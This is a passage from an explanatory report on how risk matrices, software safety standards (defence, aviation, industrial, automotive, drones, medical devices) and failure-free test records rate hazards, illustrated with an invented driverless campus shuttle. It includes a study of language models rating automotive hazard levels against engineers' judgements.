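Finer bands make this problem worse. If each band spans a factor of ten, dividing a hazard into ten equal parts always lowers its likelihood class by one, and dividing it into 100 lowers it by two. The ranking of Cox's fuel leaks also depends on how analysts divide events. An analyst who treated the ounce-sized spills as one continuing leak could have given them a higher severity and ranked them correctly.

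A team can correct much of the problem by adding the probabilities of all the hazards that lead to the same mishap and then rating the total. This works only with numerical estimates. If the team has only rated each of the ten hazards "Remote", the total could lie anywhere between one in 100,000 and one in 100, which covers both Remote and Occasional. The team then cannot tell from the log whether the vehicle's total risk of killing someone is Serious or High.

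### Scores, weights and band limits

Many organisations calculate a score for each cell instead of reading a code. Philip Thomas, Reidar Bratvold and Eric Bickel examined this practice in the oil and gas industry, according to JPT's *Inherent Flaws in Risk Matrices May Preclude Them From Being Best Practices*, a magazine digest of their 2013 conference paper. They searched a database of petroleum engineering papers and found 527 that mentioned risk matrices. They removed the 120 published before 2000, kept the 68 that both recommended and demonstrated a matrix, and discarded repeated examples, which left 30 papers. The sample covers published advice, so it does not measure how companies use matrices day to day.

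Twenty-five of the papers gave higher numbers to worse classes and five gave lower numbers. This choice can change the ranking when analysts multiply the numbers. For example, on five-point scales where 5 is worst, a hypothetical hazard that scores 5 for severity and 1 for probability has a product of 5. A second hazard that scores 2 and 3 has a product of 6, so it ranks higher. If both scales are reversed so that 1 is worst, the first hazard scores 1 and 5, again with a product of 5, and the second scores 4 and 3, with a product of 12. A lower product now means greater risk, so the first hazard ranks higher.

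Another test varied the limits of the bands. The first band of each scale stayed fixed, and a multiplier set the width of the bands between the two ends. Except where consequence scores rose with severity, the ranking depended on the multiplier, and a small change in the bands could change the order a great deal.

Scores also distort the size of the differences between risks. In one matrix that JPT describes, losses of $5 million to $20 million score 5 and all larger losses score 6. BP's losses from the 2010 Macondo oil well blowout in the Gulf of Mexico, which were on the scale of $50 billion, would score the same as a loss just over $20 million. Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel wanted to measure this distortion with a "lie factor", which compares the differences shown in a graphic with the differences in the data, but none of the 30 papers contained enough numbers to calculate it. Most of the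 papers also coloured their matrices inconsistently, so that some red cells stood for smaller risks than some yellow ones.

The order can depend on the choice of weights. Wall found no explanation for the scoring in a US Army matrix that gives probability a weight of 0.4 and consequence a weight of 0.6. He describes the result as a product, but the printed scores are weighted sums. The worst cell, with a probability score of 5 and a consequence score of 4, has a printed score of 4.4, which is 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 4. With these weights, a catastrophic event that "almost never" happens scores 2.8 and a "likely" marginal event scores 2.4. If the weights are swapped, the scores become 2.2 and 2.6, and the marginal event ranks higher.

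Organisations that want scores can avoid the faults of multiplication by using logarithmic scales and adding the class numbers. The ranking then stays the same if both scales are reversed. If each step also represents the same ratio on both scales, it follows from the arithmetic that the two should have equal weight. Organisations still have to judge where to set the band limits.

### Do two assessors give the same rating?

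The examples so far assume that everyone puts a given mishap in the same cell. In 2017, Khastgir, Birrell and colleagues wrote in *Towards increased reliability by objectification of Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment (HARA)* that hazard assessments in the automotive, aviation and process industries have problems with validity and reliability. A rating is valid if it captures the actual risk, and reliable if different assessors, or the same assessor on another day, would give the same rating. Even a perfectly designed matrix can produce a poor ranking if the ratings lack either quality.

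Assessors can disagree because they choose different outcomes to rate. Cox argues that nobody can classify severity objectively when the consequences are uncertain, and that two users may reach opposite ratings of the same risk. For the shuttle, an assessor who rates the most common injury gets 3A (Serious), while one who rates the possible death gets 1C (High), even though both use the same data and follow the definitions. The US Air Force's practice of using the outcome with the greatest risk would resolve this disagreement if every assessor followed it.

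Words for probability cause further disagreement. Wall cites research showing that people interpret these words very differently and treat probabilities below about 0.05 as zero. In MIL-STD-882E's example figures, the Occasional, Remote and Improbable levels all lie below 0.01. An assessor who relies on intuition may therefore see little difference between these levels, even though they determine which official must accept the risk.

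Written definitions reduce differences in interpretation but do not eliminate them. Under ISO 26262, engineers rate each hazardous event for severity, exposure and controllability, which is how easily the driver or other people can avoid the harm. Krisper found two problems in the standard's examples for exposure. First, engineers may rate either how often a situation occurs or what share of operating time it takes up, and the two can give different classes. For example, the shuttle meets pedestrians on every trip but may spend only a small part of each trip close to one. Second, the verbal boundaries between classes are unclear. One class covers situations that occur a few times a year for most drivers, and the next covers situations that occur once a month or more for an average driver, so a situation that arises six times a year could belong to either class.

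Such a difference can be expensive. A table converts the three ratings into an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A (least demanding) to D (most demanding), or into "QM", which means ordinary quality management is enough. Krisper estimates that moving a borderline case from D to C halves the development effort. A manufacturer therefore has a financial reason to prefer the lower of two defensible ratings.

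Trained engineers can reach fairly high agreement when the task is narrow. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAFARI*, had two functional-safety engineers independently review each of 3,000 hazard assessments from industrial car projects. After a calibration phase with shared definitions and difficult examples, the engineers agreed on about 90 per cent of the annotations, and a senior engineer settled the rest.

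This figure probably overstates how well independent teams would agree. The engineers were reviewing existing assessments, all of the same malfunction, unintended drive force in a car. The 90 per cent covers written descriptions as well as ratings, and Wu and colleagues do not correct it for agreement by chance. Even if it applied to each of the three ratings separately, and disagreements were independent, the engineers would agree on all three in only about 73 per cent of cases.

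### Caution or abolition

Cox concluded that people should use risk matrices "with caution, and only with careful explanations of embedded judgments". Julian Talbot (2018), a risk practitioner, argues that a matrix can keep a workshop on track, focus decision-makers on the highest risks and provoke discussion, which he considers "sometimes more useful than the actual rating". If one engineer rates the shuttle's failure to brake as 1C and another as 2D, they have to explain their assumptions about speed and injury.

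Julian Talbot agrees with Cox's call for caution but criticises Cox's paper for using a poor table of consequences and for grouping probabilities without describing them in words. Better descriptions would help assessors choose the same cell, but Cox's mathematical results hold even when everyone chooses correctly.

Krisper goes further than Cox and wants to replace matrices with fully quantitative methods. Analysts estimate a plausible range for each factor instead of assigning it a class. A computer then draws many random combinations from these ranges and calculates the chance of exceeding each size of loss. Managers compare the results with the losses they are willing to accept. This method avoids the arithmetic faults of ordinal scales and shows how uncertain the analysts are. For the shuttle's pedestrian detector, the range might run from one failure in 1,000 demands to one in 100,000.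 That range would reflect the analysts' uncertainty, but it might not settle which hazard to tackle first. Krisper also concedes that both kinds of method are less reliable when analysts overlook an important factor.

A fully quantitative assessment also requires judgement. Wall gives the example of a simulation of earthquake costs over 20 years. A manager who regards any total cost above 20 units as a loss would conclude that the risk is significant, while one who sets that threshold above about 27.8 units would conclude that it is not. Wall argues that the decision-maker should supply this preference, whereas in a matrix somebody else has often built it into the colours and scores.

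Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel found no published scientific study showing that matrices improve risk decisions, and they put the burden of proof on those who recommend matrices. Cox had also found little research on this question. Talbot's claim about the value of discussion is a practitioner's judgement, and a team could have the same discussion using a list of estimated ranges instead of a matrix.

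The UK Ministry of Defence takes a position between Cox's critics and his supporters. It treats the matrix as a rough technique that can draw attention to high-consequence issues. It advises against using a matrix to check whether a system meets a quantitative risk target, or as the only technique for a complex or high-consequence issue. Under that advice, assessors could use a matrix to select the shuttle's failure to brake for detailed study, but not to show that the shuttle is safe enough to carry passengers.

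### Language models as raters

Engineers have begun to use language models for hazard assessment, partly because the work is slow. In *Enhancing Autonomous Driving Safety Analysis with Generative AI*, Abbaspour, Arab and Mousavi (2024) gave two groups of four safety engineers the same automatic emergency braking system to analyse. One group worked by hand and took 100 hours. The other supervised a generative AI tool and corrected its output, which took 20 hours. The paper reports that the manual group covered 80 per cent of the hazards and the assisted group covered 100 per cent.

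Each side had only one group, so differences in skill could explain part of the result. The study also did not test whether the ratings were right or measure how often the two groups gave the same hazard the same ASIL.

Wu and colleagues tested nine language models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini-3.5-Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, on 1,000 test cases from their set of industrial assessments. Each prompt included three similar cases with the engineers' answers. The models rated severity, exposure and controllability, which determine the ASIL under the standard's table.

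The researchers measured success mainly by macro-F1, a score that reaches 1 when every answer is correct and gives rare classes as much weight as common ones. The best model, GPT-5.5, scored only 0.261 for the ASIL. It also had the highest scores for severity, at 0.514, and controllability, at only 0.216. A smaller Qwen model had the highest proportion of correct ASILs, at 53 per cent, but this is weaker evidence of skill because QM is over-represented in the data and a model can gain accuracy by choosing it often.

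For comparison, the researchers wrote a few simple rules, such as giving the highest severity class to every case that involved a pedestrian or cyclist. These rules scored 0.171 for the ASIL, better than five of the 18 combinations of model and prompting method. For controllability, they did better than 13 of the 18.

Asking the models to write out their reasoning made them more likely to give a QM rating to hazards that the engineers had graded A, B or C. This is the most dangerous kind of error, because a manufacturer that relied on the rating would apply only ordinary quality management to a hazard that engineers considered serious. The share of these cases rated QM rose from 14.9 per cent with ordinary prompts to 41.0 per cent with written reasoning. For cases graded C, the highest level in the data, it rose from 10.8 to 39.2 per cent.

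The models also graded some hazards too high. In one case, a car was slowing from 40 kilometres per hour while a pedestrian or cyclist crossed 33 metres ahead. The engineers judged that the driver could usually avoid a collision and graded the case B. A model rated severity and exposure the same as the engineers did but rated the situation almost uncontrollable, which raised the grade to D.

The benchmark measures agreement with engineers, not accident records, so it cannot show whose ratings better reflect the risk. It covers one malfunction, and the researchers did not train any model on the 1,600 cases set aside for training. A model trained on those cases might agree with the engineers more often, but it would also learn any errors the engineers share.

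## How do standards rate software when its failure rate is unknown?

The shuttle team has failure records for its brake relay but only a guess at how often its pedestrian detector fails. Engineers who write software for weapons, airliners and cars have faced this problem for decades. Under their standards, assessors rate the harm the software could cause, and developers must do more analysis and testing when that harm is greater, so nobody has to state how often the software will fail.

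In MIL-STD-882E, the US Department of Defense calls this amount of work the level of rigour. The standard explains that developers generally write software for one application, so engineers cannot estimate its reliability as they do for hardware. The work should give enough confidence that a safety function will perform as required, but the Department does not assign a probability to that confidence.

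### Defence: how much control the software has

Analysts in defence projects first place each software function in one of five software control categories. The category depends on what else could prevent a mishap if the software went wrong.

| Software control category | What the software does | Example (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| 1, Autonomous | Controls hazardous equipment, and nothing else can step in before a mishap | The pedestrian detector alone decides whether the shuttle brakes |
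| 2, Semi-autonomous | Controls hazardous equipment, but an independent safeguard has time to step in; or displays information on which an operator must act at once | A radar brake can stop the shuttle if the detector misses someone |
| 3, Redundant fault-tolerant | Issues commands that someone or something else must complete, with several independent safeguards against each hazardous condition | The shuttle moves off only if an attendant agrees, and two separate systems can stop it |
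| 4, Influential | Gives an operator safety information, but the operator need not act on it to avoid a mishap | A screen shows a bus driver where pedestrians often cross |
| 5, No safety impact | Neither controls hazardous equipment nor supplies safety information | Passenger Wi-Fi |

The category and the severity of the mishap together give a software criticality index from 1 to 5.

| Software control category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
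|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

At index 1, developers must analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and run in-depth safety tests. At index 2 they may leave out the code analysis, and at index 3 the design analysis as well. Index 4 requires only safety-specific tests, and index 5 requires no safety work.

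The Department of Defense's *Joint Software Systems Safety Engineering Handbook* (2010) describes an example project with three levels of rigour. At the lowest level, engineers trace each safety-critical requirement to the hazards it concerns. At the middle level, they add stress tests and review the safety impact of known defects. At the highest level, they also inspect the code in detail, inject faults to see how the program responds, and have someone other than the developer run the safety-critical tests. These tests must exercise every decision in the code and show that each condition within a decision can change its outcome.

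The Department warns against reading the criticality table as a risk matrix, although the two look alike. A risk assessment code of 1A describes a high risk, while a criticality index of 1 means only that the software needs the most work. If developers leave that work unfinished, the project must record the software's contribution to risk as High. The corresponding levels for indices 2, 3 and 4 are Serious, Medium and Low. The project manager then decides whether to pay for the missing tasks or ask for formal acceptance of the risk.

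In the shuttle's first design, the detector and its control software decide alone whether to brake, and a missed pedestrian could die. The function is therefore in category 1 with Catastrophic severity, which gives an index of 1. The radar brake moves the function to category 2, but the index stays at 1. A safety driver with enough time to brake would have the same effect. The software behind the bus driver's screen has an index of 3, even if a fatal collision is possible, because the driver controls the bus.

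The shuttle's software would need to reach category 3 to get an index of 2. That category requires independence, which Tran, Tran and Tran (2022) interpret strictly in *Assessing the Software Control Autonomy of System Functions in Safety-Critical Systems*. The controllers must use different data sources, make their own decisions and take their own actions, and engineers must build them to operate and fail independently. The shuttle's camera and radar are different data sources, but the two systems would not count as independently built if one team wrote both programs. Tran and colleagues also propose that software shared by several functions should take the category with the most autonomy. If the pedestrian detector also announced nearby crossings to passengers, it would still need the rigour that braking requires.

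Van Eikema Hommes questions whether less autonomy always means less risk. In aviation, pilots who shared control with automation have sometimes misunderstood what mode it was in, with hazardous results. She adds that engineers choose the category early in a design, when they may find it very hard to verify that redundant systems are independent. She considers it more conservative to set the rigour by severity alone, as civil aviation does.

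### Civil aviation: numbers for hardware and levels for software

In civil aviation, assessors classify each failure condition by its worst credible effect on the aircraft and the people in it. This severity determines a numerical target and a development assurance level. The table gives the usual values for large airliners. Its last column shows how many objectives developers must meet under DO-178C, the industry's guidance for airborne software.

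| Severity | Highest average probability per flight hour | Development assurance level | DO-178C objectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | 1 in a billion | A | 71 |
| Hazardous | 1 in 10 million | B | 69 |
| Major | 1 in 100,000 | C | 62 |
| Minor | 1 in 1,000 | D | 26 |
| No safety effect | None | E | 0 |

Engineers divide the numerical objective among the hardware parts of a system and check it against failure data, but they assign software only the assurance level. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, says that the guidelines for software deliberately avoid failure probabilities. Their purpose is to make developers find and correct errors, with more effort where errors would have worse effects. Van Eikema Hommes notes that DO-178C also rejects calculations from software reliability models.

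Aviation has no equivalent of the software control category, so the human role affects the rating through severity. Pai describes a system that uses a camera and a neural network to detect "No Entry" signs, and warns the crew when an aircraft taxis towards a restricted area. Losing this warning is rated only Minor because the pilots are also watching for the signs. The objective is one failure in 1,000 flight hours, and the corresponding assurance level is D. If the aircraft had no pilot and relied on the same network to stop, a missed sign could lead directly to a collision, so the severity and the required assurance level would both rise.

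### Factories and roads: integrity levels

The general electronics standard IEC 61508 has four safety integrity levels, or SILs. Each corresponds to a range of failure probabilities for a complete safety function, such as stopping a machine when someone opens a guard.

| Safety integrity level | Dangerous failures per hour, for functions in frequent or continuous use | Probability of failure on demand, for functions needed at most once a year |
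|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 |
| SIL 4 | 1 in a billion to 1 in 100 million | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 |

Hardware engineers calculate whether their parts' failure rates fall within the required range. Programmers instead use techniques that the standard recommends for the integrity level, such as particular kinds of review and testing.

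The choice of column changes the shuttle's rating. The team guessed that braking fails on one demand in 10,000, which would fall in the SIL 3 range of the last column. But pedestrians force the shuttle to brake about 600 times a year, so the hourly column applies. The shuttle's braking fails 0.00002 times per hour, which is too often even for SIL 1.

ISO 26262 adapts IEC 61508 to road vehicles. It uses a table to assign an ASIL from severity (S0 to S3), exposure (E0 to E4) and controllability (C0, easy to control, to C3, difficult or impossible to control). Schildbach (2018), in *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles*, shows that engineers can get the same result by adding the three class numbers, provided none is zero. A sum of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. A lower sum, or any zero, gives QM.

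For the shuttle's failure to brake, the severity is S3 because a pedestrian could die. The exposure is E4 because the shuttle meets pedestrians on every trip. The next table shows how the driver affects the result.

| Who could prevent the harm (invented) | Severity | Exposure | Controllability | Sum | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An attentive driver who can easily brake | 3 | 4 | 1 | 8 | ASIL B |
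| A driver who can usually brake in time | 3 | 4 | 2 | 9 | ASIL C |
| No driver | 3 | 4 | 3 | 10 | ASIL D |

Schildbach expects automated vehicles in general to be rated C3 for controllability, because the person on board may be unable to drive. But the definition that Van Eikema Hommes quotes from the standard also includes people near the vehicle, so engineers could count a pedestrian who jumps out of the way. In the invented figures for the shuttle, 75 per cent of braking failures injure nobody. The standard's examples allow a C2 rating only if at least 90 per cent of drivers or other road users can avoid harm, so the shuttle stays in C3 even if pedestrians avoid injury entirely through their own reactions.

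If engineers instead rate exposure by the share of running time, and the shuttle spends 5 per cent of its time near pedestrians, the class falls to E3 and the level to ASIL C.

Van Eikema Hommes gives an example of how much a driver can lower the rating. A car with adaptive cruise control leaves a motorway on a tight curve, and its radar may lose the car ahead. The collision could be fatal (S3), but engineers rate the exposure E2. They rate the controllability C0 or C1 because the driver can brake, so the situation rates QM. She doubts that anyone has shown that drivers can take over so easily. Without a driver, the controllability would be C3 and the same situation would rate ASIL B.

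As in aviation, only the hardware has a numerical target. Schildbach gives the limit for random hardware failures that defeat a safety goal as 10 per billion hours at ASIL D and 100 per billion hours at ASIL C and B. The shuttle's brake relay fails 2,000 times per billion hours. On its own, it would fail at 200 times the ASIL D limit, so the engineers would need a backup relay or a monitor that stops the shuttle when the relay fails. The pedestrian detector's software has no such limit, although the team believes the software causes most of the braking failures.

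Developers can avoid the full ISO 26262 process if they show that their software is "proven in use". Schildbach reports that at ASIL D they must show fewer than one incident per billion hours. One shuttle would take more than 300,000 years to run for a billion hours.

Engineers can also lower a part's required ASIL by giving the same task to two sufficiently independent parts, so the radar brake might allow a lower ASIL for the camera software. But Schildbach cites experiments in which independent teams writing programs for the same task were likely to make the same errors. Sharing a computer can raise a program's required ASIL. If the shuttle's passenger display ran on the same computer as the detector and could interfere with the detector's memory or timing, the display's developers would have to meet the detector's higher ASIL.

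### Drones: the risk of the whole operation

The Specific Operations Risk Assessment, or SORA, applies a similar idea to drone flights. JARUS, a group of aviation authorities that drafts common rules for drones, published version 2.5 in 2024. The method covers flights that are too risky for the simplest rules but do not need the full certification of a crewed aircraft.

The operator starts with a ground risk class, which depends on the drone's size and speed and on how many people live or gather below the route. Measures such as a parachute can lower it. The operator then finds an air risk class, from a to d, which reflects the chance of meeting a crewed aircraft. A table combines the two into a specific assurance and integrity level, or SAIL, from I to VI. For example, a final ground risk class of 4 and an air risk class of b give SAIL III. If the same drone flies in the busiest airspace,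 where the air risk class is d, the level is VI.

The SAIL determines how thoroughly the operator must meet a list of safety objectives and how strong the evidence must be. The objectives cover the drone's design, maintenance, crew training and procedures, so the level applies to the whole operation rather than a single program. Neither of its two inputs depends on how much control the software has, so two drones of the same size and speed on the same route can have the same SAIL even if a pilot steers one and a program steers the other.

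### Setting software failure to 1

A level of rigour is not a number, so analysts cannot enter it in a fault tree, a diagram that traces an unwanted event back through the combinations of failures that could cause it. When several independent failures must all happen, the analyst multiplies their probabilities. The Department of Defense explains in its handbook that analysts have traditionally assumed the software will fail, setting the probability of software errors to 1, when they have no analysis or assurance evidence to support a lower value.

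Smith (2018), in *Verifying Software Control Categories (SCCs) Using Quantitative Fault Tree Analyses (FTAs)*, assumes that an operator fails one time in 1,000 and a hardware safeguard one time in 10,000. If the software acts alone, the probability of the unwanted event is 1. If an operator can still prevent the event, the probability is one in 1,000. If two independent hardware safeguards must also fail, it is one in 100 million. The result depends entirely on the operator and hardware safeguards around the software, so Smith suggests using it to check the software control category.

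The next table shows what this convention does to the shuttle. Each figure is the expected number of deaths over one shuttle's life.

| Design | Braking fails on one demand in 10,000 (the team's guess) | Braking always fails (software set to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Initial | 0.0015, 1C High | 15, 1A High |
| With lower speed | 0.0003, 1D Serious | 3, 1A High |
| With emergency brake as well | 0.00003, 1D Serious | 0.3, 1A High |

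The right-hand column shows how much of the claimed safety depends on the team's guess about the software. It is not a forecast, since the university would withdraw the shuttle long before it had killed 15 people. Without the guess, the emergency brake would have to fail on fewer than one demand in 3,000 to bring the fatal collision down to the Remote band, but in the track tests it failed in 18 of 200 runs. The radar also needs a program to interpret its signals, and an analyst who set that program's failure probability to 1 would count the emergency brake as no protection at all.

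The 2006 edition of IEC 62304, the international standard for medical-device software, also required manufacturers to assume that software would fail with a probability of 100 per cent. They then assigned the software to class A, B or C according to how severe an injury its failure could cause, with class C requiring the most development work. Software that could make an infusion pump deliver a fatal overdose would be in class C. A hardware safeguard, such as a mechanical limit on the flow, could lower the class by one step. Since a 2015 amendment, the class has depended on the risk that remains after all risk controls outside the software are applied. The manufacturer can still estimate how likely an overdose is to injure a patient, because the assumption covers only the software's failure.

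Civil aviation calculations err in the other direction. The numerical objectives apply only to hardware, so engineers leave software errors out of the total, which has the same effect as setting their probability to 0. A defence analyst and an aviation analyst could therefore enter probabilities of 1 and 0 for the same program, and neither would be an estimate of how often it fails.

The Department of Defense allows a software failure probability below 1 if analysts support it with sound engineering and statistical judgement. Its handbook describes projects that lower the value as developers complete the rigour tasks, but also says that assigning probabilities to software faults "is not a mature discipline". Smith shows how sensitive the result can be to this value. In his model of a fictitious launcher, lowering it from 1 to 0.1 reduces the probability of an accidental launch from about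 one in a million to about four in a trillion, less than a 250,000th of the first figure.

Making one software event ten times less likely can reduce the total by at most a factor of ten. The much larger drop in the model's total implies that most of the original total came from combinations of at least six software events, whose probabilities the model multiplied as if they were independent. If those events shared a cause, as the failures of Ariane 5's two inertial units did, the true reduction could be close to a factor of ten.

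### Does more rigour mean fewer dangerous failures?

Engineers who inspect code and inject faults will probably find errors that others miss, but it is harder to know how much the failure rate falls from one level to the next. The Department of Defense describes the reduction as "a qualitative engineering judgment". In aviation, the hardware objective for a catastrophic failure is 100 times stricter than for a hazardous one. The software level for catastrophic failures has 71 objectives, two more than the level for hazardous failures, and more of them need an independent check. DO-178C contains no estimate of how many failures these additions prevent.

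Salem, Kirschbaum and colleagues (2024), in *Risk Management Core*, similarly criticize ISO 26262 for not stating what level of risk its ASILs are meant to achieve or how much its measures reduce the risk. They think this was workable for driver assistance, because a driver could overrule the system and human driving served as a reference for acceptable risk. That reference is missing when nobody is driving. European Union rules now require manufacturers of automated driving systems to define their own acceptance criteria, and an ASIL does not show whether a vehicle meets them.

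A direct test would compare the failure records of similar programs written at different levels of rigour. The comparison would be hard to interpret even with good records, because the Department of Defense advises developers in its handbook to keep safety-critical functions few and simple and to separate them from other code. If programs at the highest level failed less often, the reason could be their simplicity rather than the extra inspections.

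Rigour also has little effect on some of the errors that matter most. Van Eikema Hommes reports that most software-related accidents come from wrong or missing requirements rather than from code that departs from them. If the shuttle's requirements leave out slowing down beside parked vans, developers could test every line of the program without preventing a collision with a child who steps out. The thorough requirements analysis that the defence scheme prescribes for indices 1 to 3 might catch the omission, but only if the engineers thought of the situation.

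Tran and colleagues open their paper with the two crashes of Boeing 737 MAX airliners, which killed 346 people. In both, flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down because a sensor gave it a false reading. The software worked as Boeing had designed it. Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and correct it quickly, and had rated the severity accordingly. An error of that kind lowers the required level of rigour before the developers start work, and even very careful work at the lower level may not expose it.

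Defenders of the standards can answer part of this criticism well without claiming that a level corresponds to a failure rate. The Department of Defense presents its criticality index as a way to direct limited time and money to the software that could do the most harm. That purpose requires only that extra work usually removes some errors. Schildbach adds that engineers cannot test software as exhaustively as hardware and that they widely agree on the importance of the development process. Airliners offer some support, since they have flown for decades with software developed in this way and coding errors have caused few crashes. But airliners also have backup systems, trained crews and close supervision, so their record cannot show how much the assurance levels contributed.

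Schildbach writes that finished systems have far lower failure rates than those in ISO 26262, but he gives no failure data to support this. He also describes a legal reason to follow the standard. In some countries, including Germany, a manufacturer can avoid liability for a defect that nobody could have detected with the current state of technology, and experts largely equate that state with ISO 26262. Companies would therefore have a reason to comply even if the extra rigour prevented few accidents.

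The defence is weaker when engineers use a level as a failure rate. IEC 61508 makes this easy because it ties each SIL to a range of failure probabilities. An engineer who develops a program with SIL 3 techniques might assign it a rate of one failure per 10 million hours in a fault tree. That figure comes from a table heading, and only records of the program in operation could show whether it is right.

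## How much operation does it take to measure a failure rate?

An engineer can test the claim that a program fails once in 10 million hours by running the program and counting its failures. But 10,000 hours without a failure would be almost as likely if the program failed once in 100,000 hours. The rarer the failures, the more hours of operation it takes to tell a good program from a mediocre one.

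### Conditions for counting failures

Dividing failures by hours gives a useful rate only if engineers define a failure beforehand and notice every one. Many failures on public roads go unreported. *Driving to safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) gives rates of 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles driven in the United States. Allowing for unreported ones raises these rates to 103 and 382. Test drivers also take over when a collision looks likely, so developers have to work out whether the vehicle would have crashed without them.

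Engineers must also count exposure, using demands rather than hours if the shuttle often circles an empty campus. Operation during the count must resemble future use. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that the same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another. When they wrote, nobody could measure how demanding an environment was, so engineers could not convert a failure rate from one environment to another. A shuttle's record on a quiet campus is therefore weak evidence of how it will perform in a city centre. The system must also stay the same during the count, because any change to the software may add a fault.

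### What a record without failures shows

Suppose the shuttles run for T hours without a braking failure, and that failures occur independently at a constant rate λ. The probability of such a record is e^(−λT). To find the 95 per cent upper bound, we look for the rate at which the record would have only a 5 per cent chance:

e^(−λT) = 0.05, so λT = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3 and λ ≈ 3 / T

If the true rate were higher than 3 / T, the shuttles would have had more than a 95 per cent chance of failing at least once. Similarly, after n demands without a failure, the probability of failure on demand is below about 3 / n, with the same confidence. This also applies to a neural network's test images, if they are a fair sample of those it will process in use.

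The shuttle team guessed that braking fails once in 50,000 hours. To support that figure, its shuttles would have to run for 150,000 hours without a braking failure, which would take one shuttle 50 years or ten shuttles five years. In that time, pedestrians would force them to brake about 30,000 times. A shuttle that only just met the claimed rate would have a 5 per cent chance of passing this test. To have a 90 per cent chance, it would have to be about 28 times as reliable as claimed.

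A test with failures still gives an upper bound on the failure rate, but a higher one. With one failure, the bound is the rate at which there would be a 5 per cent chance of seeing one failure or none. If m is the expected number of failures at that rate, then e^(−m)(1 + m) = 0.05, so m ≈ 4.7. With two failures, m is about 6.3.

The next table applies these bounds to the shuttle, to aviation's limit for catastrophic failures and to US road deaths. The *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road safety agency, gives 1.10 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles in 2025, down from 1.19 in 2024.

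| Failures or deaths seen | Upper bound on the rate | Shuttle: one braking failure in 50,000 hours | Aircraft: one failure in a billion hours | Road deaths: 1.10 per 100 million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 / T | 150,000 hours | 3.0 billion hours | 272 million miles |
| 1 | 4.7 / T | 237,000 hours | 4.7 billion hours | 431 million miles |
| 2 | 6.3 / T | 315,000 hours | 6.3 billion hours | 572 million miles |

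The team must choose the length of the test in advance. If it extends the test after each failure until the record passes, it has more than a 5 per cent chance of accepting a shuttle whose failure rate is higher than claimed.

The road benchmark also changes, and as human driving becomes safer, a driverless fleet needs more miles to show that it is no worse. Potter, in *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History*, reports a rate of 1.02 for the first half of 2026, which would raise the requirement from 272 to 294 million miles.

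No airline could fly the required hours. A thousand aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year would take 1,000 years to reach 3 billion hours. The limit of one failure in a billion hours is still sensible, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that met it would have about a 10 per cent chance of such a failure in 30 years, according to a calculation quoted by Littlewood and Strigini. That implies about 100 million flying hours. If the whole fleet retired without a failure, its record would support a bound of only one failure in 33 million hours, which is 30 times weaker than the limit.

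### Why testing cannot reach the rarest failures

In 1993, the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli examined whether other kinds of testing could close this gap. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* uses the example of a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, or one failure in 10 billion hours. With 10,000 copies running continuously, the first failure would take 114 years on average. A test that stops at the first failure is also a poor one. If it has a 5 per cent risk of rejecting a system that meets the requirement, it has a more than even chance of accepting one that fails ten times as often.

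Programmers usually repair each fault as they find it, so an engineer might extrapolate the improvement instead of testing the final version, a method called reliability growth modelling. Butler and Finelli applied it to a program whose probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the aviation target. The last fault alone would take about 340,000 years to appear.

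Littlewood and Strigini found similar diminishing returns in tests of a command and control system. After 40 failures, the testers had run the system for 22 times its estimated mean time to the next failure. After 130 failures, the estimated mean had more than tripled, but the total testing time was 70 times the new mean. Testers tend to find the frequent faults first. The rarer faults take longer to find, and removing each one improves the program less. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

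Another approach is to have three teams write the same program separately and let the majority decide each output. Suppose each version fails on one run in a million and the program runs once a second. Butler and Finelli calculate that the system fails about once in 100 million hours if the versions fail independently, but could fail as often as once in 100 hours if they do not. John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found that the versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

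Engineers cannot determine whether more reliable versions fail independently just by testing them. If two such versions failed together once in 10 million hours, a test of 100 years would probably contain no joint failure. Engineers who took this as proof of independence could calculate a failure rate hundreds of times too low.

Littlewood and Strigini see two options when the required failure rate is too low to measure. Regulators can judge the software on other grounds, as civil aviation does with its assurance levels, or designers can avoid needing such reliable software. British nuclear plants used the second option. Under their guidelines, no one could assume that safety-critical software fails on fewer than one demand in 10,000, so the plants needed separate safety mechanisms. Engineers can test a claim of one in 10,000 with 30,000 demands.

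Despite these limits, reliability is still worth measuring where possible. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. Standards are therefore unlikely to require it, and engineers who do only what a standard requires may miss chances to reduce risk.

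### Miles for a driverless fleet

Kalra and Paddock applied the zero-failure bound to the US death rate for 2013, which was 1.09 per 100 million miles, and obtained 275 million miles, all of which would have to be driven without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

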